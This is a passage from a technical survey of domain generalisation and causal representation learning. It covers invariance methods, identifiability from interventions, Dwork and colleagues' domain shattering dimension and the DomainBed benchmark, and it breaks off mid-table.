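Matching at several layers helped most when the layers became narrower, as the theory suggests. But using separate groups of environments, as the proof requires, did not improve accuracy. For every method, Chen and colleagues chose the settings with the highest test accuracy, so the figures are optimistic, although this applies equally to ERM and IRM. They also made the spurious feature's covariance vary, which is the kind of change that matching detects.

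### When the spurious covariances stay the same

Environments 1 and 3 in the example have the same spurious variance. Subtracting one covariance matrix from the other gives zero, so this pair gives ISR-Cov no information. IFM's guarantee also requires the covariances to vary. ISR-Mean still works, but it needs d_s + 1 environments, no fewer than IRM.

Variation in only some of the spurious features is also not enough. If only the variance of s1 changed, the difference matrix would identify s1 but not s2, and s2 would be mistaken for an invariant feature. Wang and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that all spurious features share one variance in each environment, so any change affects all of them. Chen and colleagues avoid it by using the random matrix, which almost surely changes every direction. Real environments, such as two hospitals with the same scanner, may not satisfy either condition.

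### When the invariant features shift

Matching can also discard a feature that the learner should keep. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of smoking and lung cancer. The share of smokers may differ between hospitals while the effect of smoking on the diagnosis stays the same. Suppose that 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have the disease. Smokers then make up 71% of those with the disease in a hospital where 20% of patients smoke, and 91% in a hospital where half do. Matching rejects smoking as spurious because its distribution given the diagnosis differs between the hospitals. IRM's test accepts it because the risk for a smoker is 20% in both.

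In the three-variable example, where X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, matching can select the wrong feature. Environments A and B differ only in the noise of X2, so only X2's distribution given Y changes between them. Matching then correctly keeps the cause and discards the effect. Environment C differs from A only in the variance of X1, which rises from 1 to 4. This changes the average of X1 given Y from Y/2 to 4Y/5, but X2 is still Y plus the same noise, so its distribution given Y stays the same. With A and C, matching therefore keeps the effect and discards the cause.

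The appropriate principle depends on the direction of causation. If the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, we can expect the distribution of the features given the label to stay the same across environments. The models behind IFM, ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov assume this direction. If the features cause the label, as smoking causes cancer, we can instead expect the distribution of the label given the features to stay the same.

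Such shifts can also affect methods based on an invariant classifier in practice. Wong and colleagues made two versions of the coloured digits. In the first, some digits have more label noise than others. In the second, the mix of digits also differs between environments. They tested ERM, IRM, VREx (which penalises differences in error between environments) and their own method, weighted risk invariance (WRI).

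| Method | Test accuracy with the same mix of digits (%) | Test accuracy with a shifted mix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8 | 51.1 |
| IRM | 67.2 | 61.3 |
| VREx | 67.4 | 58.2 |
| WRI | 75.1 | 74.7 |

VREx does worse because even a perfect invariant predictor has a higher error in an environment with more of the noisy digits, and VREx penalises that difference. The drop for IRM is about as large as its uncertainty over five runs, so it may be due to chance. Wong and colleagues selected the models using data from the test environment. Their experiment did not include a method that matches distributions given the label.

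WRI weights each example by how common its invariant features are in the other environment before comparing errors, so that both errors refer to the same mix of cases. This lets it tolerate the shift that makes matching fail. However, the learner must estimate the weights while it is still learning which features are invariant, and the procedure is not guaranteed to converge. Even with suitable weights, the theorem for linear regression requires more environments than spurious dimensions, whereas the guarantee for matching requires only a logarithmic number.

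## Recovering causal variables that are not measured

Matching feature distributions finds the invariant features only as a group. This is enough for prediction, but it does not separate the invariant variables from each other or show which causes which. Causal representation learning is meant to do both. It treats the observations, such as pixels or gene activities, as mixtures of a smaller number of latent causal variables. The learner has to recover the variables, the causal graph that connects them and the way they are mixed from the same data.

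The mixture is usually an invertible function that turns the latent variables Z into the observations X. It is the same in every environment, while the equations or noise terms of the latent variables change. Even in the best case, the data do not determine the order or scale of the variables, so a recovered temperature could be in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

### Why noise shifts are no longer enough

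*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two latent variables, in which Z2 causes Z1. The noise terms e1 and e2 are independent and have variance 1.

- Z2 = e2
- Z1 = −Z2 + e1
- X1 = −2 Z1 + 2 Z2
- X2 = 2 Z1 − Z2

Substituting the first two equations into the others gives X1 = −2e1 + 4e2 and X2 = 2e1 − 3e2. The data are therefore fitted perfectly by another model, in which the latent variables are e1 and e2 themselves and neither causes the other. A second environment in which e2 has variance 1/4 does not rule out this model. A hundred environments that changed only the variances would not rule it out either, because the equations for X1 and X2 hold whatever the variances are.

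When the variables are measured, Montagna needs only three environments of this kind to identify a whole graph. Here they are not measured, so a learner can mistake the noise terms for them. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, point out the same problem in nonlinear models and therefore assume hard interventions.

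### Latent variables with no arrows between them

The task is easier if the latent variables do not cause one another. It is then a problem of nonlinear independent component analysis.

A single environment is not enough to recover two independent Gaussian variables with the same variance from a linear mixture. Their joint distribution is the same after any rotation, so the learner cannot distinguish the true axes from rotated ones. If a second environment quadruples the variance of one variable, the coordinates along tilted axes become correlated there, and the learner can reject those axes. A nonlinear mixture can bend the axes as well as rotate them, so ruling out every wrong answer takes more environments.

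From here on, let d be the number of latent variables. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) proves that 2d + 1 environments are enough to recover them from any smooth, invertible mixture. The latent variables must be independent within each environment, and the learner must know which environment each observation came from. The slope and curvature of each variable's log-density give 2d numbers per environment. The theorem requires a base environment and 2d others whose differences from it in these numbers are linearly independent.

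Gaussian variables are too simple for that theorem, but *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) covers them. It shows that kd + 1 environments are enough, where k is the number of parameters needed to describe how each variable's distribution changes. If only the variances change, k is 1, so d + 1 environments are enough. If the means change as well, k is 2, so 2d + 1 are enough. If only the means change, no number of environments is enough, because a rotated set of variables with suitably rotated means always fits.

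In one simulation, a neural network mixed five latent variables, and the data came from 40 environments with 1,000 observations each. The correlation between the recovered and true variables was above 95%, while three comparable models without environment labels failed to recover them. The theory requires at most 11 environments for five variables of this kind, so the simulation used more than three times as many as needed.

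### One intervention per variable

Squires and colleagues allow the latent variables to cause one another, but assume that both the causal equations and the mixture are linear. They prove that d + 1 environments, a base environment and one with a hard intervention on each of the d latent variables, are enough to recover the graph, the equations and the mixture. The learner does not need to know which variable was intervened on in each environment.

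The proof compares precision matrices, the inverses of the covariance matrices. The precision matrix of X is a sum with one term per latent variable. Each variable's noise, scaled to variance 1, is a weighted sum of the observations, and the variable's term is the vector of those weights multiplied by its own transpose. In the example, e2 = X1 + X2 has weights (1, 1), and e1 = 1.5 X1 + 2 X2 has weights (1.5, 2). An intervention on one variable replaces only that variable's term.

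Z2 has no causes, so lowering its variance to 1/4 only rescales its term:

| | Base environment | Z2 has variance 1/4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row for X1 | 3.25, 4 | 6.25, 7 | 3, 3 |
| Row for X2 | 4, 5 | 7, 8 | 3, 3 |

The difference has rank one, since both of its rows are multiples of (1, 1). The entries of (1, 1) are the weights of Z2, so the learner can now identify X1 + X2 as a causal variable.

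Suppose we add an environment with a hard intervention on Z1, which cuts the arrow from Z2 and gives Z1 independent noise of variance 1. A term with weights (0.5, 1), those of Z1, replaces the term with weights (1.5, 2). These vectors point in different directions, so the difference from the base has rank two, which shows that Z1 has a cause. The intervention also makes Z1 independent of Z2. Up to scale, X1/2 + X2 is the only combination uncorrelated with X1 + X2 in this environment, so it must be Z1. Regressing Z1 on Z2 in the base environment then gives the strength of the arrow, −1.

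With more variables, the learner starts with the environments whose difference from the base has rank one, because it can use them to identify the variables without causes. It then removes those directions from the other differences. When a difference has only one dimension left, the learner can use it to identify the next variable.

Soft interventions weaken the result. Squires and colleagues exclude those that change only the noise variance of a variable that has causes, because these also leave a difference of rank one, and the learner would mistake the variable for one without causes. From other soft interventions, the learner can recover which variables are upstream of which, but not which arrows are direct.

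They also prove that d interventions are necessary in the worst case. In the example, the environment that changes only Z2 does not rule out the rival model, but the intervention on Z1 does. If the variables are measured, only d − 1 single-variable experiments are needed.

Other researchers have relaxed the linear assumptions without raising the number of interventions needed. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) proves that d interventions are still necessary and sufficient when the mixture is nonlinear, as long as the latent equations are linear and the noise is Gaussian. The paper relates this count to Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold for invariant prediction, which also grows by one environment per latent dimension. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) reports that one hard intervention on each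 latent variable is still enough when there are more latent than observed variables, but only if the noise is non-Gaussian.

The method needs large samples. Squires and colleagues tested it on 500 random models with five latent and ten observed variables, and the errors fell as the sample grew from 2,500 to 250,000. They also fitted a model to gene activity in lung cancer cells with ten different mutations, then generated new data from that model. The method recovered the model from the new data, but they used between 1 million and 100 million samples, while the original dataset had 90,000 cells.

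### Two interventions per variable

von Kügelgen and colleagues let both the mixture and the causal equations be nonlinear, with no particular form. They prove that two different hard interventions on each latent variable are then enough, which makes 2d environments. No base environment is needed.

Suppose that two environments both cut Z1 off from its causes but give it different distributions. The ratio of the observations' density in the first environment to their density in the second then depends only on Z1. The mixture affects both densities in the same way, so it cancels, as do the terms for the other latent variables. If Z1 is Gaussian with variance 1, and its mean is 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, the logarithm of the ratio is Z1 − 1/2. The learner can therefore calculate Z1 from the observations without knowing the mixture. In general, the ratio must always rise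 or always fall as Z1 increases, and the learner then recovers Z1 up to a change of scale, which may be nonlinear.

This argument requires the learner to know which environments form a pair, though not which variable the pair targets. But Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* that, for single-variable interventions, knowing which environments share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets, apart from the names of the variables.

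With only two latent variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues need just a base environment and one hard intervention on each variable, rather than a pair, unless the distributions are finely tuned to one another. They tested this case on 50 simulated systems, fitting a separate model for each possible graph and assignment of intervention targets. In most systems, the model with the correct graph and targets fitted new data best, and only that model recovered the latent variables.

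### Many variables at once

When the d variables are measured, randomising half of them in each experiment reduces the number of experiments to about log2(d) + 1. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, show that the number also grows logarithmically for latent variables, even if the learner does not know which variables are targeted. They assume linear equations and a linear mixture. Their interventions remove a variable's noise as well as its causes, so the variable stops varying.

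In a linear mixture, each latent variable moves the observations along one fixed direction. If an environment holds some variables constant, the observations there vary only within the space spanned by the other variables' directions. The learner can isolate one variable's direction by intersecting these spaces across all the environments in which that variable varies.

This works only if every pair of variables is separated in both directions. For any Zi and Zj, some environment must hold Zi constant while Zj varies, and another must hold Zj constant while Zi varies. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2013) had studied such designs, known in combinatorics as completely separating systems, for choosing experiments on measured variables. Five environments can separate eight variables:

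| Environment | Held constant | Still varying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z1, Z2, Z3 | Z4, Z5, Z6, Z7, Z8 |
| 2 | Z4, Z5, Z6 | Z1, Z2, Z3, Z7, Z8 |
| 3 | Z1, Z4, Z7 | Z2, Z3, Z5, Z6, Z8 |
| 4 | Z2, Z5, Z8 | Z1, Z3, Z4, Z6, Z7 |
| 5 | Z3, Z6, Z7, Z8 | Z1, Z2, Z4, Z5 |

Z1, Z3 and Z7 are the only variables that vary in both environments 2 and 4, and of these only Z1 also varies in environment 5. The three spaces therefore share a single line, the direction of Z1.

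Suppose instead that environment 3 let Z1 vary, so that only environment 1 held it constant. Z1 would then vary in environments 2, 3 and 5, which are the ones where Z2 varies. The spaces for those three environments would share a plane containing both directions, and the learner could not identify which line in that plane belonged to Z2. This would happen because the set of environments that hold Z1 constant, {1}, would be a subset of the corresponding set for Z2, {1, 4}.

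Each variable therefore needs a set of environments that neither contains nor lies inside any other variable's set. K environments allow at most C(K, ⌊K/2⌋) such sets (Sperner's theorem), which is the number of ways to choose half of the environments, rounded down if K is odd. Four environments allow 6 sets and five allow 10, so eight variables need five environments. Twelve allow 924 and thirteen allow 1,716, so 1,000 variables need thirteen.

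The learner can work out the targets by counting dimensions. In environment 2 the observations span five dimensions, so five variables still vary there. The spaces spanned in environments 2 and 4 share three dimensions, so three variables vary in both. The counts for all combinations of environments determine how many variables vary in exactly each set of environments. The separation condition ensures that no two variables vary in exactly the same set.

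Once the learner knows the mixture, it can calculate the latent variables and treat them as measured. To find the arrows, Lee and colleagues use the base environment under two noise settings, chosen so that the ratio of the two noise variances is different for each variable. This is the linear case of Montagna's method, in which one auxiliary environment is enough.

Lee and colleagues' model includes the base environment and all K others under both noise settings, which gives 2(K + 1) datasets, or 12 for eight variables and 28 for 1,000. But the argument needs both settings only in the base environment, so K + 2 datasets would be enough, or 7 for eight variables and 15 for 1,000, compared with 9 and 1,001 for Squires and colleagues.

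Lee and colleagues also say that nobody needs to design the interventions carefully in advance. Without careful design, the number of environments needed can still grow logarithmically, but achieving the smallest counts requires it. If each environment held each of 1,000 variables constant with probability one half, the chance of failing to separate a given pair in a given direction would be (3/4)^K after K environments. About 65 environments, five times the minimum but still far below 1,000, would give a 99% chance of separating every pair in both directions.

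### The data behind a logarithmic count

Unlike most work in this area, Lee and colleagues' paper also gives error bounds for finite samples. Let n be the total number of samples, p the number of observed variables, and r the largest number of latent variables that still vary in any of the K environments. If the samples are spread evenly and the mixture is well behaved, the average error per column of the estimated mixing matrix is at most proportional to √(r log(pn)/n). Halving this bound takes roughly four times as much data. The only earlier bound that Lee and colleagues know of, for single-variable interventions, shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

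The learner recovers the whole graph with high probability if every arrow's coefficient exceeds a constant times √(d² log(pn)/n). Doubling the number of latent variables or halving the weakest coefficient therefore requires about four times as many samples. The theorem does not specify the constant. If it were 1, a problem with 1,000 latent variables, 10,000 observed ones and coefficients of at least 0.5 would require more than 100 million samples, even though thirteen interventions and two noise settings would be enough in principle. The paper's main text reports no experiments, so it is unclear how the method performs with realistic amounts of data.

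### From linear mixtures to images and text

Images are not linear mixtures of the things they show. Averaging a picture of a cow on the left of a field with one of the cow on the right gives two faint cows, whereas under a linear mixture it would give one cow in the middle. Theorems for nonlinear mixtures avoid this problem, but they still require the mixture to be invertible. A cow hidden behind a barn violates that requirement, because a learner cannot recover its position from the pixels.

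Text is a further difficulty because words are discrete and these theorems generally concern continuous observations. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that their result also covered discrete data, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their experiments suggest that recovery from discrete data may still be possible.

The interventions are also hard to achieve. Lee and colleagues suggest using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to perturb several genes at once. But if a perturbation left a variable with even 1% of its variance, the observations would still vary along that variable's direction, and with unlimited data the method would classify the variable as not intervened on. Measurement noise, which the model leaves out, causes a similar problem by adding variation in every direction.

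Ng and colleagues argue that soft interventions are common in genetics, for example when researchers use RNA interference to reduce a gene's activity. They also expect real environments to change several mechanisms at once. Several earlier results allow multiple targets but depend on hard interventions. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) recovers each latent variable from a linear mixture if the interventions are hard. According to *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024), sufficiently varied hard interventions on unknown sets of variables identify the whole graph, but soft ones identify only which variables are upstream of which.

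### General environments

Ng and colleagues call environments "general" if the interventions may be soft, may affect any number of variables, and have unknown targets. They prove that the whole latent graph can be identified from such environments, even if the mixture is any smooth, invertible function. In their main theorem, each latent variable is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, and the functions may change between environments but cannot be linear in all of them.

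Like Montagna and Locatello, they prove their result by finding and removing one sink at a time. As a function of a sink, the log-density is a parabola with the same curvature everywhere, because the sink's noise is Gaussian and no other variable depends on it. The third derivatives that measure changes in this curvature are therefore zero. They are generally not zero for a variable with effects, because its nonlinear influence on those effects changes the curvature. The learner finds each sink's causes before moving to the remaining variables.

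To use these derivatives, the learner needs enough environments for all of them to vary independently. Connect every pair of latent variables that are adjacent or share an effect, and let e be the number of connections, t the number of triangles and s the number of sinks. Ng and colleagues give the required number of environments as at least

3d + 3e + t − 2s + 1

A chain of three variables has two connections, no triangles and one sink, so it needs 9 + 6 + 0 − 2 + 1 = 14 environments. An earlier theorem by Zhang and colleagues needs only 2d + e + 1 environments, or 9 for the same chain, but it recovers the connections without their directions.

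The table compares the main results for eight latent variables, including the base environment where there is one.

| Result | Mixture | What changes between environments | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | linear | several variables held constant at once, plus a noise shift | 7 |
| Squires and colleagues | linear | one hard intervention per variable | 9 |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | smooth and invertible | two hard interventions per variable, in known pairs | 16 |
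| Hyvärinen and colleagues | smooth and invertible | the distributions of variables with no arrows between them | 17 |
| Ng and colleagues | smooth and invertible | any mechanisms, by unknown interventions | 44 for a chain, over 150 if every pair is adjacent |

Even with enough environments, the learner's estimate of a variable may mix that variable with any of its direct causes that also directly cause all of its effects. A sink has no effects, so all of its direct causes meet this condition, and the learner may be unable to separate the sink from any of them. In the chain Z1 → Z2 → Z3, the learner recovers Z1 and Z2 individually, but its estimate of Z3 may combine Z2 and Z3.

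Soft interventions cause this ambiguity because, as *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (2023) notes, they leave the causal relations between latent variables in place. A hard intervention on Z3 would make it independent of Z2, which would help the learner separate them.

In simulations with three latent variables, Ng and colleagues recovered the correct graph both for this chain and for a graph in which two variables cause a third. The estimate of Z3 was less clean than those of the other two, as expected from the theorem. They have not yet applied the method to real data.

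## How many environments suffice for accuracy in new ones, without finding causes

A rural clinic that adopts a diagnostic system may not mind whether the system relies on causes of the disease or on their side effects, as long as it makes few errors there. Dwork and colleagues ask how many environments a learner needs to keep its error below a threshold in almost every new environment, when it is free to use spurious features.

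### Average, almost-all and worst-case goals

Dwork and colleagues give an example with two predictors. The first is wrong 30% of the time in every environment. The second is never wrong in half of the environments and wrong 50% of the time in the other half. ERM pools the data and selects the second because its average error is 25%, even though it is no better than chance in half of the environments.

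*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) compares three goals. The average-case goal is a low mean error over a distribution of environments, such as the hospitals that might adopt a system. The worst-case goal is a low error in the worst possible environment, which no learner can guarantee from finitely many environments without restricting how environments may differ. Eastwood and colleagues prefer a goal between these two, a low error in a chosen share of environments, such as 95%. They fix the share and minimise the error, while Dwork and colleagues fix the error and limit the share of environments that exceed it.

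A learner can need many environments even if it only has to predict well on average across new ones. Wang, Wu and Zhang prove in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* that, in the hardest cases, a learner needs four times as many environments to halve its excess error over the best predictor, even if it knows the distribution of each sampled environment exactly.

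### One assumption and one algorithm

The model of Dwork and colleagues has few parts:

- a family of environments, and a distribution over it from which the training environments and the new ones are independent random draws
- a class of candidate predictors
- an error threshold τ and a margin α

The one substantial assumption is that some predictor in the class has an error of at most τ − α in every environment, though it need not be the best predictor in any of them. The environments need not be related in any other way, so no causal graph is assumed, and even the equation for Y may change between environments. The learner succeeds if its predictor's error exceeds τ in at most a small share q of environments.

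The algorithm, a variant of ERM, selects the predictor whose largest error across the training environments is smallest. In the example with two predictors, it selects the one that is wrong 30% of the time in every environment. The learner needs enough labelled data from each training environment to estimate these errors well.

In the three-variable example, where X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, environments A and B differ only in the noise of X2, which has variance 1 in A and 4 in B. The min-max algorithm selects 4/5 X1 + 1/5 X2, the best rule for B, the harder environment. This rule still uses the spurious feature, X2. In a new environment where the noise has variance v, the rule's squared error is (16 + v)/25, so it does at least as well as the causal rule when v ≤ 9. The pooled ERM rule does so only when v ≤ 6.

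### The domain shattering dimension

The number of environments the learner needs depends on how freely the predictors can succeed in some environments and fail in others. A predictor succeeds in an environment if its error there is below τ − α, and fails if its error is above τ. A set of environments is shattered if, for every way of dividing it into two groups, some predictor succeeds throughout the first group and fails throughout the second. The domain shattering dimension is the size of the largest shattered set.

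With τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, the four predictors in this table shatter two hospitals:

| Predictor | Error in hospital 1 | Error in hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| h2 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| h3 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| h4 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

A learner can't infer from a predictor's success in hospital 1 whether it will succeed in hospital 2, since h1 and h2 do equally well in hospital 1 but differ in hospital 2. If h3 had an error of 0.25 in hospital 1, it would neither succeed nor fail there, and these predictors would no longer shatter the pair of hospitals.

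A predictor can succeed or fail in each environment, so n environments have 2^n possible patterns of success and failure. To shatter them, a class needs a different predictor for each pattern, so a class of 1,024 predictors can shatter at most 10 environments. The dimension, which is the largest number of environments the class can shatter, may be far lower because it also depends on the family of environments.

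If the environments are similar enough, the dimension falls to 1. Suppose no predictor's error differs by more than α between any two environments. A predictor with an error below τ − α in one of them then has an error below τ in all of them, so no two environments can be shattered, and one environment is enough. More generally, if the environments form m clusters, and each predictor's error in any environment is within α/2 of its error at the centre of that environment's cluster, the dimension is at most m.

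Two hospitals can be similar in this sense even if they treat a different mix of patients. Suppose that the correct diagnosis for each kind of patient is the same everywhere, and that each kind is at most about 10% rarer or 11% more common than in a reference hospital. A bound derived by Dwork and colleagues then implies that if a predictor meets an error threshold of 0.3 in one hospital, its error in another differs by at most 0.07.

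The dimension can also be 1 when the environments are very different. In a family that varies only the noise of X2, every linear rule that uses X2 becomes less accurate as the noise grows. No rule can succeed in a noisy environment and fail in a quieter one, so no two environments can be shattered, even if v ranges from 1 to 10,000. But one environment is not enough here, because a learner that saw only A would give X1 and X2 a weight of one half each, and this rule is worse than the causal one whenever v is above 3.

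If Y had ten effects like X2, each with its own noise variance, a linear rule would succeed in an environment from this family when a weighted sum of the ten variances, with no negative weights, stayed below a limit. Such rules can shatter at most ten environments, so the dimension would be at most 10. The bound therefore grows with the number of spurious dimensions, as the requirement for IRM does.

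### Upper and lower bounds

To see why the algorithm works, suppose there are 1,024 predictors and the learner can measure their errors exactly in each environment it sees. A predictor that fails in more than 5% of environments has a chance below 0.95^194, or about 1 in 21,000, of not failing in any of 194 random environments. The chance that any of the 1,024 predictors is this unreliable and still passes all 194 is therefore below 5%. The min-max predictor has no failures in the environments seen, because the assumption guarantees that at least one predictor has none. The learner can therefore be 95% confident that its predictor fails in at most 5% of the family. Doubling the number of candidates adds only about 14 environments to the number needed.

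This argument breaks down for infinite classes, such as all linear rules. What matters then is how many patterns of success and failure the predictors can produce on a finite set of environments, and the domain shattering dimension D limits that number. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of environments in which the min-max predictor's error exceeds τ is at most a constant times

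(D log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

where n is the number of training environments. The best predictor's error has to be slightly below τ − α, to allow for sampling error within each environment. Apart from logarithmic factors, the learner needs on the order of D/q environments, so halving the tolerated share of failures roughly doubles the requirement.

Their lower bound has nearly the same form. The proof starts with D shattered environments and gives each a twin. The twin mixes cases from the original, with their labels flipped, with cases that every predictor gets right, in proportions that stop any predictor from doing well in both environments. A coin toss decides which of each pair exists. These environments are rare, and every predictor is right in the common environment, so most draws are uninformative. A learner that has not seen which of a pair exists can only guess. It needs at least D/(16q)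 environments to succeed in every such case with more than 75% confidence. For D = 10 and q = 5%, this is 13 environments, far fewer than the 194 that are certainly enough for 1,024 predictors.

The two bounds apply to slightly different problems. The lower bound applies to an error threshold slightly below τ, and it may require adding the twins to the original family. Without the twins, the dimension can greatly overstate how many environments are needed. For example, if no kind of patient appeared in more than one hospital, a learner who knew the whole family in advance could combine the best predictor for each hospital into one, without any training data. Dwork and colleagues also acknowledge that the dimension is generally hard to compute, so a researcher with real hospitals cannot easily use it to work out how many are enough.

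### The link to the VC dimension

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A cutoff rule that labels a number positive if it is at least t has VC dimension 1, because no cutoff can label the smaller of two numbers positive and the larger negative. Linear classifiers with p input features have VC dimension p + 1.

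Dwork and colleagues prove that a class with VC dimension d has a domain shattering dimension of at most O(d log(1/α)) for any family of environments. So if a class can be learned from a finite sample in one environment, a finite number of environments is enough to learn a predictor for almost all environments in the family, provided the margin is positive.

The logarithm appears because an environment averages over many inputs. Suppose the true labels alternate along a line. As the cutoff moves past each point, the error of the cutoff rule alternately rises and falls. If the labels alternate in different places in different environments, cutoffs can succeed in different combinations of environments, even though the VC dimension is 1. Shattering k environments takes 2^k cutoffs, so the error in one environment has to rise and fall many times, and each change has to be small. Dwork and colleagues'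 construction shatters four environments at a margin of 0.01 and seven at 0.001. They prove that no construction can do better by more than a constant factor.

Without a margin between success and failure, there may be no limit to the number of environments needed. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) studies predictors that may return several labels, such as a list of possible diseases. A predictor succeeds in an environment if, for each label, it omits that label in less than a chosen share of the cases where it is the true one. Without a margin, linear predictors with two or more inputs can shatter any number of environments. The required number becomes finite, and grows in proportion to the number of inputs, if the inputs given each label are Gaussian and their covariance changes between environments only in overall scale.

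A finite bound can still be too large to be useful. The VC dimension of a neural network with millions of weights can be in the millions, and no benchmark has that many environments. For such a network, the theory gives a practical number of environments only if they are similar enough to keep the domain shattering dimension low.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

If a new environment is a mixture of those already seen, a predictor's error there is a weighted average of its errors in the originals, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The min-max algorithm minimises this largest error, which also limits the error in every mixture. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, call generalising to such mixtures interpolation. They model extrapolation by letting some weights be slightly negative,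 while still requiring the weights to sum to 1.

In the two original training environments for the coloured digits, colour disagrees with the label in 20% and 10% of images. An environment with 15% disagreement is an equal mixture of the two, whereas the test environment, with 90%, requires weights of 8 and −7, since 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%. This extrapolates far beyond "slightly negative" weights.

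Wang, Wu and Zhang tested interpolation in a version of this experiment. They drew each training environment's share at random between 0% and 100% and tested at 50%, where colour carries no information about the label.

| Training environments | ERM accuracy (%) | IRM accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| 10 | 72.3 | 66.9 |
| 192 | 74.4 | 72.9 |

The best invariant predictor would reach 75% accuracy. With many environments, red suggests one label in some and the other label in others. These associations offset each other, so even pooled training learns to ignore colour. The experiment used default settings for every method, so it is weak evidence for ranking ERM above IRM. It also does not show that ERM would succeed at 90% after training only at 10% and 20%.

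Rosenfeld and colleagues found that a single test environment was not informative enough to compare how hard the two tasks are, because in either task an adversary who wants to maximise the error always chooses one of a few extreme combinations. They therefore studied a repeated game. In each round, the learner chooses a predictor, the adversary chooses the weights of a new environment, and the learner then sees that environment. The learner's regret is its total error minus that of the best single predictor chosen with hindsight.

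For interpolation, the smallest regret a learner can guarantee over T rounds grows like log T. For extrapolation, it grows at least like √T, even if the adversary has to fix the whole sequence in advance. Ignoring constants, the average regret after 100 rounds is about 0.05 for interpolation and 0.10 for extrapolation, and both tend to zero. ERM achieves the log T rate if the learner retrains on all past environments after every round, and a version with random noise added to the objective achieves the √T rate.

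The computational difference is much larger. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume error curves shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. A mixture of such curves has the same shape, but a negative weight subtracts one curve from another, which can leave many separate low points. They prove that keeping the average regret near zero under extrapolation is NP-hard, even against the adversary who commits in advance. The noisy version of ERM achieves its rate only if a separate procedure solves this optimisation problem. If the adversary can respond to each choice, no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret shrinks to zero.

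These results do not imply that ERM is safe in new environments. Low regret means only that the learner does nearly as well as the best fixed predictor, which may be poor. The results also assume that the learner keeps receiving new environments to train on. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider ERM's failures in practice a sign that reweighting the seen environments may be the wrong model of extrapolation.

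### New environments from a different source

Dwork and colleagues were motivated by the problem of transferring medical research from leading hospitals to remote communities. But a remote clinic is not a random draw from a collection of leading hospitals, so their guarantee does not cover it, even with data from more of those hospitals.

A predictor that meets a guarantee for 95% of environments can also fail systematically in one kind of environment. If 4% of the hospitals in the source are rural, the predictor may fail in every rural hospital and still meet the guarantee. If 40% of the hospitals that later adopt the system are rural, such a predictor will fail in at least 40% of the adopting hospitals. The causal rule in the three-variable example has an error of 1 however noisy X2 becomes, but it relies on Y's equation staying the same. The guarantee of Dwork and colleagues does not need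 that assumption.

*Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) lets an adversary choose both the training environments and the new one. No learner can guarantee low error in this setting, because the training environments may all be identical and the new one entirely different. The paper instead compares the learner with the predictors whose error stays within a set limit in every training environment. In any new environment, the learner's error must be at most slightly larger than that of the worst of these predictors.

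Their theorems concern classification, but the three-variable example shows how such a guarantee depends on the environments. Here the survivors are the linear rules in X1 and X2 with a squared error of at most 1 in every environment seen, and X2's noise has variance 100 in the new environment.

| Noise variances seen | Largest weight on X2 among survivors | Error of the worst survivor in the new environment |
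|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 and 4 | 2/5 | 16.4 |
| 1, 4 and 49 | 1/25 | 1.08 |

Ten more environments with variance 1 would not change the first row, but one environment with variance 49 brings the guarantee close to the causal rule's error.

The guarantee also requires labelled examples, and in the worst case their total number grows in proportion to the number of training environments times the VC dimension. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu show that this total no longer depends on the number of environments if survivors may exceed the limit in a small share of them. With 1,000 hospitals, allowing failures in 1% reduces the labels needed roughly tenfold, but it also admits more survivors, which weakens the guarantee. Allowing some failures also reduces the labels needed when the environments are drawn at random, but the number of environments must still grow with the domain shattering dimension.

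Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu prove that, in the worst case, a small labelled sample from the new environment, the clinic, reduces the amount of data needed from the hospitals by at most a constant factor. The sample starts to help substantially only when it is nearly large enough to train a predictor for the clinic on its own.

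## DomainBed: invariance methods against ordinary training on real images

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty algorithms for domain generalisation, but had tested them on different datasets, with different neural networks and different ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared fourteen algorithms under the same conditions, including ERM, IRM, CORAL and VREx. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released their software and its seven image datasets as DomainBed, which later studies still use.

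Each dataset in DomainBed has a few environments. The benchmark holds out one environment for testing, trains on the others, and repeats this until every environment has been held out.

| Dataset | What differs between environments | Environments | Left for training | Spurious dimensions IRM could rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
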